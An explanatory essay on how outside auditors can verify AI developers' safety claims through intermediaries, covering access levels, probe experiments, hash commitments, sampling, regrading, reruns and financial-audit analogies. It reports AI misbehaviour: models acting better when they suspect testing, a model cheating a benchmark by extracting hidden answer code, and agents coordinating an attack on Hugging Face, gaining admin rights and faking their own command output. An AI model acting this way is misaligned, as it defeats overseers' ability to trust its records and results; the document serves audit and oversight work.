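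An auditor who gets her records through an intermediary should assess her access to the model separately from her information about it. She might have white-box access, including the model's full weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but know little about its history because she sees only a hand-picked set of the developer's evaluation results. A short evaluation period can undermine both access and information. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods ranged from no time before release to more than 20 working days, and that Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

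*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes which tests each level of access allows. With black-box access, an auditor can try to provoke bad behaviour and test how the model handles unfamiliar material. With grey-box access, she can look for hidden triggers that make the model misbehave, known as backdoors, or steer the model's internal activity and observe how the output changes. With deeper access still, she can retrain the model and compare its safety before and after, or trace the circuits that produced an answer. The paper also describes "de facto" white-box access, which lets her run any of these processes indirectly but not copy the model.

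They compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope. However, a list of possible tests does not show how often those tests expose a false claim. Tlaie is also one of Charnock's co-authors, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

### What deeper access has found

A better way to find out is to give auditors a problem whose answer the organisers already know. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published such an exercise, called an auditing game, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the hidden objective, while the team that could only query the model through a programming interface did not.

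If a developer had claimed that this model had no hidden objective, the better-equipped team would have rejected the claim, and the other team would have had no grounds to. But that better-equipped team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. This matters to anyone working through an intermediary, because a developer could offer the weights inside a secure enclave and still refuse the training data. The experiment was also small, with one game and a handful of teams.

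Apollo argues for access to internals mainly because of evaluation awareness. The o3 experiment required researchers to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow. Anthropic suppressed internal signals of evaluation awareness in two of its models and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Apollo wants evaluators to be able, at a minimum, to see a model's raw reasoning and internal activity, fine-tune it, and test versions with weaker safeguards. If a developer has a tool for suppressing evaluation awareness, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get an equivalent. It also wants developers to justify any access that their own testers have and outsiders lack.

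Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from these rules, but the o3 result supports its argument well. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, a test that doesn't remove that suspicion is biased in the developer's favour. Apollo goes further and says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects black-box results. That is a sensible precaution for claims about deception, but it matters less for claims that don't depend on the model's motives, such as the accuracy of a grading program.

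### When data can replace access

Goyal and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, measured how much an audit loses when access shrinks and whether other resources can make up for it. They simulated the auditor with a probe, here a small neural network that receives whatever an auditor would see and learns to give a verdict. They then varied three things:

- access, from the model's output alone, through the raw score or word probabilities behind it, to the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the computation), starting with the layer nearest the output;
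- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts;
- computing power, measured by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds and scored the probe on cases it had not seen in training. A level curve connects the combinations that score equally well. If an auditor can move along the curve by giving up some access and adding data, the curve shows how much data makes up for the lost access. If no amount of data restores the score, data cannot replace that access.

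| Audit task | Models audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and computing power |
| Detect swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access to internals |
| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

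The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average prediction for one group and its average for another:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Goyal and colleagues trained the classifiers on artificial data, rewarding a large gap in some and penalising it in others, to produce a wide range of gaps to estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a difference between averages of outputs. The outputs already contain what the auditor needs, and her main problem is having too few of them. A refusal rate is also an average of outputs, so an auditor checking one would probably do better to bargain for more transcripts, fairly drawn, than for access to the model's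 internals.

The swapped-response task is closer to the problem of a dishonest intermediary. The auditor sends a query, and the developer may return the model's real response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing the closest input that received the opposite prediction with similar confidence. They scored the probe by how well it separated honest responses from swapped ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of how much data or computing power it had.

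The probe's performance depended mainly on its access to the model. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. Extra data helped up to about 100 queries per model. An auditor who receives only labels, such as "refused" or "complied", is in a similar position to the probe with bare predictions. If she has no other knowledge of the model, she can't tell a plausible wrong label from a right one, however many labels she receives.

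For lie detection, the transcripts came from Liars' Bench, which labels each reply as honest or a lie. The models had to say whether a statement was true, under instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

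On average, access to the first hidden layer added 0.13 to the score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts partly made up for a lack of access to hidden layers. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers, but only about 0.06 with them. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, the probe still scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts.

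The trade-off between access and data also depended on the model. Using only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added much more for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule that set the same level of access for every model would give some auditors too little and others more than they need.

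### When more access makes the verdict worse

These good scores came from testing the probes on the kind of lies they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model falsely denying that it knows an answer when a user says they intend harm. With the most data and full access, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model under similar pressure picked an answer other than its usual one, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47).

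In that setting, deeper access made the results somewhat worse. Scores were highest when the probe received a summary of the word probabilities and fell when it received hidden layers. For probes with access to hidden layers, using more than about 560 transcripts also tended to lower scores on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probe learned details specific to the lies it was trained on, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive, and that richer data contained more of these details. A larger probe raised scores slightly, by 0.03 on average.

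This result complicates the argument for internals. An auditor rarely has examples of the exact kind of subversion she fears, so she would have to train a detector on something else, such as instructed lies. The detector might then pass a subversive model with high confidence. Goyal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which deception detectors with access to internals only slightly outperformed those without it. Internals can still be useful, since the probes usually did better with one hidden layer than with none, and Apollo's editing experiment doesn't rely on a trained detector. But granting access to internals doesn't by itself make a developer's claim about deception verifiable, because the auditor still has to show that her method catches the kind of deception in the claim.

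These numbers all measure the effect of access to models. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to records through an intermediary, so their results don't show how much an audit loses when an employee picks 100 transcripts out of 1,000. No one in the fairness or lie detection tasks removed the bad cases before the probe saw them. The dishonest developer in the swapping task passed on real internal activity for the wrong input, but a developer that controls the records could also alter their contents. The classifiers were tiny, the lies came from a benchmark, and the charts of trade-offs show the best of 64 runs, which makes the auditor look more effective. The researchers suggest extending the method to documentation and logs. To measure the loss from an intermediary, such an experiment would also need someone to drop, swap or summarise records while the auditor tried to detect the changes.

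## Checking the records an intermediary supplies

Suppose a developer reports that its coding agent broke a safety rule in 100 of 20,000 test runs, a failure rate of 0.5%. As in the refusal test, the auditor gets her records from the developer's own staff, here the evaluation team. She needs to know whether anyone left records out, changed them or scored them wrongly. She can find out a good deal by taking seven steps in this order:

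1. Obtain a commitment to the full records before naming a sample.
2. Compare the number of runs with an independent count, such as one from computing logs.
3. Draw the sample with her own random numbers.
4. Regrade the sample from the transcripts.
5. Rerun some of the tests.
6. Compare the results with a second source.
7. Ask for signed statements about whatever she still cannot test.

The order matters because a developer that knows the sample in advance only has to clean up the records in it.

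### Committing to the records

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files that produce the same string. If the developer sends the auditor a hash of its full records on Monday, she can detect whether it swaps in different records on Tuesday.

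With a single hash of the whole archive, though, the auditor would need the whole archive to check anything. A hash tree, devised by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle in the late 1970s, removes that need. For eight records, the developer hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. The developer repeats this until one hash, the root, is left, and sends it to the auditor.

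If she later asks for record 3, the developer sends it with three other hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. She then calculates:

```
h3    = hash(record 3)
h34   = hash(h3 and h4)
h1234 = hash(h12 and h34)
root  = hash(h1234 and h5678)
```

If her root matches the one she received earlier, record 3 was in the committed set, in that position and in exactly that form. She learns nothing about the contents of the other seven records. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to each check, so a set of 20,000 needs 15 hashes per record. With SHA-256, a common hash function, those hashes total 480 bytes.

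When committing to its records, the developer should add a random string to each one before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who receives the hash of a very short record, such as a score, could work out the score by hashing every possible value. Each record also needs its run number, and the commitment should include the total number of records, so that the developer can't use one clean record to answer two requests.

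The developer should commit to the records as it produces them, ideally at the end of each day of testing, and send the root to someone outside the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) had to rely on a late copy of one record. OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through a message board improvised in the cache of a software repository. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the end of the period under investigation. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on a cluster running the repository, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied them. The investigators thought it unlikely that this had changed the board much but could not rule it out. If they had been given a root from 13 July, they could have checked the later copy against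 it.

Data can also disappear from tools that companies provide to outsiders. NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Jan. 6 posts disappear from Facebook's transparency tool* reports that posts from around the time of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol went missing from CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for researchers to track what people posted. A commitment would have let researchers prove that the collection had changed, though it would not have kept the posts there.

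A commitment can't show that the records were true or complete when the developer made it. If the evaluation team deleted 150 runs on Sunday, the remaining records will still match a root computed on Monday.

### Counting the runs

Suppose the agent actually made 20,150 runs and broke the rule in 250 of them, a rate of 1.24%. The team removed 150 of the failed runs and then committed to the other 20,000, which contain 100 failures. Every remaining record is genuine, and the published figure of 0.5% is correct for the set the auditor receives.

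An auditor can detect omitted runs by comparing the number of runs in the commitment with the number in other records. The software that assigns jobs to the company's chips usually keeps its own log, and the system that passes queries to the model may too. If the job log lists 20,150 runs and the commitment covers 20,000, the auditor knows that 150 are missing without having seen them. The comparison works best when different people keep the two records for different purposes, since someone hiding a run would then have to remove it from both. Logs from a cloud provider are better still because the developer can't edit them.

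The count of runs has to be precise. The missing runs are only 0.74% of the total, and some runs take much longer than others, so an auditor would never notice the difference from the overall computing bill. She needs a log that lists individual runs, preferably with consecutive numbers, and she needs to agree with the developer beforehand on what counts as a run.

A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty. Runs crash, and engineers launch some just to check that the test software works. But the auditor can work out how much the gap could matter by treating every missing run as a failure:

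(100 + 150) / (20,000 + 150) = 1.24%

If the developer then proves that 120 of the missing runs crashed before the model produced any output, 30 remain unexplained, and the worst case falls to 130 in 20,030, or 0.65%. This gives an honest developer a good reason to keep records of its discarded runs. An auditor who gets no explanation can report the worst case alongside the published figure.

A count will still miss tests that the developer ran on a machine whose logs the auditor doesn't know about. A signed statement from the developer about such machines gives some protection, and so do fresh runs of the test.

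### Drawing the sample

Once she has the commitment and the count, the auditor generates random numbers and requests the records at those positions. She must not let the developer generate them. If the team had left all 250 failures in the set, a random sample of 600 would contain about seven failures on average, but about 6% of such samples would contain three or fewer, suggesting a failure rate of 0.5% or lower. A team that could privately try 50 sets of random numbers would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that produced such a sample. If the developer worries that the auditor might deliberately select unfavorable records, they can take the random numbers from a public source that neither controls, such as a lottery draw held after the commitment.

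Say she draws 600 records and finds 3 failures. That is 0.5%, but the rate in the full set could be higher, because her sample may have missed some by luck. Statisticians express this with a one-sided 95% upper limit, the rate p at which a sample of 600 would contain 3 or fewer failures only 5% of the time:

P(3 or fewer failures in 600 runs, each failing with probability p) = 0.05

Solving for the limit gives about 1.3%. If she draws 2,000 records and finds 10 failures, the limit falls to about 0.85%. The table shows what she can conclude from these results if the team removed 150 failed runs before committing.

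| Records she checks | Failures she finds | Upper limit for the committed records | True rate for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 1.3% | 1.24% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.85% | 1.24% |
| All 20,000 | 100 | 0.5% (exact) | 1.24% |

When records are missing, a sample of 600 doesn't let the auditor rule out the true rate. A sample of 2,000 leads her to rule it out wrongly, and reading all 20,000 makes her certain of the wrong figure. Sampling the remaining records can't reveal that others are missing, so an auditor with limited time should check the number of records before enlarging the sample.

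Sampling does better against altered records. If the developer changed 1% of them, the chance that 299 random checks include at least one altered record is

1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 95%

She needs an independent original to compare with each record she checks. Without one, she could read 299 forged transcripts and notice nothing, because a forgery can look exactly like a real transcript. She could compare scores with the transcripts, if she trusts them, and transcripts with a log from the server that ran the model. The fewer records have been altered, the more she has to check to find one. If the team had relabelled 150 of its 20,000 runs (0.75%) as successes, she would need about 400 checks for the same 95% chance of finding one.

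### Regrading the sample

The reported rate also depends on what the grader counts as a failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave METR (2026) an extreme case. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon from the same runs in three ways:

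| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It discovered the cheating only by examining how the model reached its answers. An auditor who had only a table of successes, even an authentic one, could not have known that the result could vary by a factor of more than 20.

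In the worked example, she should therefore get the written definition of a failure, regrade all 600 transcripts and compare her scores with the developer's. If the developer's grader found 3 failures and she finds 9, her estimate of the failure rate triples to 1.5% and the upper limit doubles to about 2.6%. The disagreement may come from a lenient grader or an ambiguous rule, and she can usually tell which by reading the six disputed transcripts. She should also choose her own definition before she sees any scores. Otherwise, the developer can reasonably object that she picked the one that gave the worst result.

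Auditors may be tempted to have an AI model regrade long transcripts, as Wijk and colleagues did with roughly 1,300, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. One of their AI analysts missed a large amount of data in an early draft of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception also missed that agents had faked the output of their own commands. The investigators noticed the fakes in later analysis, and then found at least 96 successful cases with a search designed for transcript tampering. An auditor who uses such a grader should read a random sample of transcripts herself, including ones that the grader passed.

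Those fakes are a problem for every step described so far. Agents had worked out how to intercept a command and return output they chose themselves, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained such output. The cases investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. But even if OpenAI had committed to these transcripts as soon as they appeared and passed them on unaltered, parts of them would still have been wrong. When the model under test can tamper with its own records, the auditor needs logs from a system that the model can't access.

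### Rerunning the tests

An auditor who reruns the test can detect that failures are missing from the old records, which she cannot do by sampling those records. If the agent's true failure rate is 1.24%, it should fail at about that rate in her runs too.

These models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor won't get identical transcripts and has to compare failure rates. Suppose she decides in advance to question the developer's figure if she sees 7 or more failures in 600 new runs. If the true rate is 0.5%, she will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. If it is 1.24%, she will catch the problem only about 61% of the time. With 2,000 runs and a threshold of 16 failures, the false alarm rate is about 5% and she catches the problem about 97% of the time. That many runs is expensive for an agent that works for hours on each task, though it may cost less than a dispute over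 server logs.

The comparison is fair only if the auditor has the same version of the model, with the same instructions, tools and filters. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also asks for interviews with staff and for either complete transcripts or environments for reconstructing what happened.

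### Finding a second source

The Hugging Face investigation is a good example of a completeness test. OpenAI supplied both the agents' transcripts and the contents of the message board, so the investigators had two records of the same events. Each message an agent posted should also appear in its transcript. Wijk and colleagues could therefore trace a random sample of messages back to transcripts to estimate how much was missing.

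The investigators' early transcripts, about 285 in all, came from a search for signs of the intrusion, such as particular keywords. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only 3 of those 15 to a transcript in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

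OpenAI responded by supplying 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the earlier set. This time it used a simple search for any agent that had accessed the message board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action and 6 more to the agent that probably or certainly wrote them, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that agents in the new set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. One miss in 100 gives an upper limit of about 4.7% for the missing share, so "over 95%" is about right, but "well over" depends partly on their other evidence. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity.

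OpenAI had collected both sources, so someone intent on deception could in theory have removed matching entries from both. But that would have been much harder than dropping some transcripts, and OpenAI helped confirm that its own earlier selection was incomplete. The test also covered only what passed through that board, and agents had communicated elsewhere.

Facebook's mistake in the data it gave Social Science One, a research consortium, took far longer to surface. The data showed how people interacted with links, but *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that it covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those whose activity on political pages made their leanings clear. Researchers had used the data for two years, according to *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Adam Smith, 2021).

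Most of the steps above would have missed this error. Facebook could have committed to the data, and any random sample from it would have been genuine. A count might have caught the error if researchers could have compared the number of people the data covered with the number of Americans on Facebook. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it by comparing the data with figures on popular posts that Facebook had published in August 2021, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021).

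Another team had already seen a sign of the problem without recognising it. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) explain in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* that fake news made up 10% of clicks in Facebook's data, but 7% in two comparisons built from the audience research firm Nielsen's data. In the original paper, they had left open whether other differences, such as mobile versus desktop use, could account for the gap. After Facebook added the missing users, its figure also fell to 7%.

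An auditor can easily explain away a gap of three percentage points between two data sets that differ in several respects. To guard against this, she can write down, before comparing them, how large a gap she expects from the known differences and what she will do if the gap is larger.

The error mattered less for this study than researchers feared. The study's main finding was that the Facebook data overstated the share of clicks going to fake news because it included only links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times. That finding held after the correction, but the overstatement fell from fourfold to threefold. Omitting the users had made Facebook look worse than it was, which fits an honest mistake better than a cover-up. But an auditor who looks only for omissions that make the developer look better could miss one like this.

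### Wirecard and the missing bank balances

A second source can fail, as happened with the German payments company Wirecard. According to the European markets regulator ESMA, Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. The accountancy firm EY had audited the company for a decade.

Some of the money was supposedly at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, where a trustee looked after it. Between 2016 and 2018, EY did not check directly with OCBC that the money was there, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. Instead it relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee. Even if that is right, the trustee could presumably have authorised the bank to answer EY, and a refusal would have been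 informative.

EY had an earlier warning. In early 2016 it asked the trustee's firm to confirm the balances and break them down by company. Wirecard's managers scrambled to explain the trustee's written answer, as The Irish Times reported in *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), so it evidently didn't match the company's account. The trustee then confirmed that he held the cash. EY should have given this second answer very little weight, because a source that changes its answer after the company under audit gets involved is no longer independent.

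KPMG had trouble getting originals too when it carried out a special audit of Wirecard. The NZ Herald reported that KPMG received no bank statements proving that about €1 billion had reached one escrow agent, and could not determine whether the bank confirmations sent to Wirecard's regular auditor were reliable. Wirecard's former head of accounting later admitted forging documents that KPMG had requested, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Irish Times article *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). He denied involvement in the wider fraud.

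The deception ended when the banks themselves were asked. By then, two banks in the Philippines were supposedly managing the accounts. Both told EY that they could not match the account numbers and publicly denied that Wirecard was a client, according to Philstar (2020).

Even if Wirecard had committed to all its documents and let EY sample them at random, the forged confirmations would have passed. EY needed evidence from someone who knew the real balance and whom Wirecard could not instruct, and it needed to be sure it was talking to that person. In the fraud at the Italian food company Parmalat, which came to light in 2003, the auditors sent a confirmation request to an address that Parmalat had given them, which belonged to one of the company's lawyers (Fortune, 2020).

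AI evaluations often have no outside party that can confirm a result the way a bank can confirm a company's balance. If the developer wrote the test, ran it on its own machines and graded it, nobody else may know the true result. The nearest equivalents to the bank are a cloud provider that ran the jobs, a contractor that did the red teaming or a government institute that tested the same model. The auditor should write to them herself, at an address she has looked up independently, and ask them to reply directly to her.

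### What AS 2310 requires

Financial auditors in the United States have detailed rules for evidence that reaches them through an intermediary. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of listed companies, adopted a new standard on confirmations in 2023. It acted partly because auditors were using electronic communication and intermediaries more, and because inspectors kept finding problems with how auditors used confirmations (Federal Register, 2023).

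PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires the auditor to obtain confirmation of cash held by a third party or to get the evidence directly from a knowledgeable outside source. For example, the auditor can look at the account on the bank's secure website. The auditor must choose the items to confirm, and must send the requests and receive the replies directly. If a reply goes to someone else, the auditor asks the sender to resend it directly to the auditor. If nothing arrives, the auditor treats the request as unanswered.

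An intermediary may carry the requests and replies electronically, but only after the auditor has done three things:

- understood the controls that the intermediary uses to prevent anyone from intercepting or altering messages;
- determined whether those controls are well designed and work in practice;
- assessed whether the company under audit could override them, for example through ownership, a business relationship or a contractual right.

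The auditor should not use the intermediary if the company could override the controls, or if the controls are inadequate and the auditor can't make up for that with further procedures beyond asking questions. In either case, she must contact the source directly or find other evidence. An auditor who tested the controls months earlier also has to consider what has changed since.

According to the standard, asking the source to fill in a figure may give more reliable evidence than stating the figure and asking whether it is right. So an auditor should ask a cloud provider "How many jobs did this account run in May?" without mentioning the figure of 20,000. The standard also warns against relying solely on requests that need a reply only if the recipient disagrees, because silence could mean that the recipient never read the request.

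Applied strictly, the override test would exclude most of today's intermediaries in AI audits. The developer's own staff fail it by definition, and so does any technical system the developer can reconfigure. AS 2310 also covers intermediaries that only carry messages between an auditor and a bank. It doesn't allow an intermediary to choose which balances to confirm, whereas an AI developer's staff often choose which transcripts the auditor will see. An auditor who can't avoid such an intermediary can still apply the standard's fallback and look for other evidence, which the count, the reruns and the second source provide. How hard an intermediary is to override depends partly on who appoints and pays it.

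### Asking for signed statements

An auditor usually can't prove that the developer has no unlogged test machines, or that nobody trained the model on the test questions. But she can ask the developer to state formally that both are true.

METR used what it called an assurance checklist in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the capabilities it had measured and the results of monitoring the model's reasoning were not misleading. METR's own AI-assisted review of that reasoning had separately helped it determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. METR therefore used the answers to support its own test rather than replace it.

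Lucas Sato of METR explained in an online comment that METR had redacted some details of the checklist and its specific language. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions, but readers could not check the exact wording, which matters in a signed statement. For example, a developer that trained on the tests by accident could truthfully sign "we did not intentionally train on these tests" but not "we did not train on these tests."

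The practice has continued with GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier review. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of how far companies can rely on their models' written reasoning. The evidence included the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible, METR's measurements of performance without reasoning on four benchmarks, and experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be. The experiments provided evidence about the models' behavior, but METR could hardly test the companies' statements about their intentions.

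Answering questions formally can also make a company check its facts. In a review of Anthropic's risk report, METR asked for similar assurances and followed up in writing and in interviews. The questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Finding these miscommunications was probably more useful than any signed assurance, and it happened because METR kept asking questions after the first answers.

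As evidence, a signature is weak when the developer gives it and strong when the developer refuses. Suppose that 99% of developers with complete records would sign a statement saying so, and that 90% of those with incomplete records would sign it too, through dishonesty or ignorance. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever signing is the normal thing to do. If the auditor starts out 70% confident, a signature raises her confidence to about 72%:

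(0.70 × 0.99) / (0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 72%

A refusal lowers it to about 19%. KPMG met a refusal of this kind at Wirecard. Geoffrey Smith reported for Investing.com that KPMG had asked management for a final declaration of completeness and had not received one when its investigation ended on 27 April 2020. Eight weeks later, Wirecard announced that the money was missing.

A signed statement is more useful to an auditor if it contains facts that someone could later disprove. For example, a named person could state that the job log lists 20,150 runs, that the team excluded 150 of them for the reasons in an attached list, and that no other machine ran the test during those dates. The statement should also say how the signer checked this. "The records are complete to the best of our knowledge" commits the developer to very little. With the specific statement, the developer can't blame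 a misunderstanding if a leaked log later shows 21,000 runs, and that risk may persuade a careful lawyer to question the evaluation team before anyone signs.

Even a precise statement from an honest signer can be wrong. Facebook apparently didn't know that half of its US users were missing from the data. If Social Science One had asked for a signed statement that the data covered all its US users, Facebook would probably have given one in good faith.

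## Protecting secrets without hiding the findings

Nearly every check in the seven steps requires a developer to show an outsider something it would rather keep private. Developers won't share secrets with an auditor who can't protect them, but they could hide a bad result if they were free to call anything a secret. The two sides therefore have to agree on what is secret, who may see it and what happens to findings that depend on it.

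### What can leak

An audit puts at least five kinds of secret at risk.

| Secret | Who would gain | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model designs and weights | Competitors and foreign states | Copy the model or build a similar one |
| Raw reasoning transcripts | Competitors, and people trying to get past the safeguards | Train another model on the reasoning, or learn how the model decides what to refuse |
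| Hazardous technical content | Criminals, terrorists and hostile states | Follow the instructions, or reuse the request that produced them |
| Users' data | Criminals, and anyone with an interest in a particular user | Commit fraud or blackmail |
| The auditor's private tests | The developer under audit and its competitors | Train a model to pass |

Hurel and colleagues collected examples of such leaks. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A contractor working for Anthropic left open a folder listing websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. Insiders are also a danger. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. None of these cases involved a safety audit, but an auditor could be as careless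 as that contractor.

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and model weights. This works for a claim about refusals, which an auditor can count without the weights, but less well for a claim that training did not reward subversion, which she can hardly check without training data. When she doesn't yet know what she is looking for, nobody can say in advance what information is necessary, so in practice the developer decides.

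### When the developer sees the test

Auditors also have secrets to protect. If an auditor tests a model through the developer's usual interface, her prompts reach the developer's servers in readable form. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that even a contract and a promise not to log anything may fail to keep those prompts out of later training data. Someone could add them deliberately to improve the next score, or they could be added by accident, for example if a program that collects conversations for training picks up the auditor's too.

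Trask and colleagues cite one study that found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. Another found that such leaks inflate scores, and that the inflation grows with the size of the leak and of the model. Many of the paper's contributors work at Google, which rents out the kind of secure hardware they recommend, but the evidence about leaks comes from other papers. That evidence is mostly about benchmarks in general, though, and a small set of private prompts is presumably less likely to leak.

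An auditor can test whether a developer's model was trained on her prompts by holding some of them back. Suppose she writes 400 weapons requests, splits them randomly into two halves and uses one half in spring. In autumn she runs both halves on the developer's new model, which refuses 198 of the 200 used requests but only 180 of the 200 held-back ones. The failure rate is 1% on requests the developer could have seen and 10% on those it couldn't, which is much too large a gap to be chance. The most likely explanation is that the used requests, or close copies of them, got into training. The gap doesn't show whether this was deliberate, but the auditor should base her verdict on the 10%. She will also need fresh requests next time, because running the held-back half exposed it.

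Keeping tests secret puts an honest developer at a disadvantage, because it can't point out ambiguous requests or a crude grader if it can't see them. The auditor could release a small random sample of the tests after the audit and never use them again, or ask an independent expert to review the whole set. There are also technical ways to hide the tests from the developer and the model from the auditor.

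### One intermediary or several

A developer worried about leaks might prefer a single body to hold every company's records and deal with all the auditors. Fewer people would see the secrets, but whether that would reduce the risk of a leak depends on the arrangement the body replaces.

Suppose there are five developers, and any organisation holding their records has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. If five auditors each hold all five developers' records, the chance of at least one breach is

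1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%

and any breach exposes all five developers. A single custodian would cut that to 2%, a large improvement. But if each auditor holds only one developer's records, each developer already faces a risk of 2%. Moving everything to one custodian leaves that risk the same, and means that a breach exposes all five developers at once.

In practice, the 2% chance of a breach would change, because a custodian for the whole industry could afford better security but would also attract more capable attackers. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case,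 and it has since spent more on security.

Hurel and colleagues describe a case that looks more like the failure of a central custodian. In 2025, attackers stole login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The tokens let them extract large volumes of data from the companies' accounts without breaking into each company separately.

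A single custodian would also hold the secrets of competing companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described a proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The custodian could follow that rule only by running separate teams that don't share records, which would remove much of the simplicity of having one body.

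Exposure also depends on the kind of intermediary, and the developer's secrets and the auditor's tests don't always face the same danger.

| Intermediary | Exposure of the developer's secrets | Exposure of the auditor's private tests |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Lowest, because outsiders receive only what staff send | Highest, because staff see any test they run |
| An independent custodian or lead auditor | One more organisation to breach, with several developers' secrets if it serves several | Low if it runs the model itself, high if it uses the developer's interface |
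| A government body | Similar to a custodian, but more attractive to foreign spies | Low if it runs the model itself, though officials see the tests |
| A technical system | Low if the hardware and software work as intended, but results can still reveal secrets | Low if the developer can't read the inputs |

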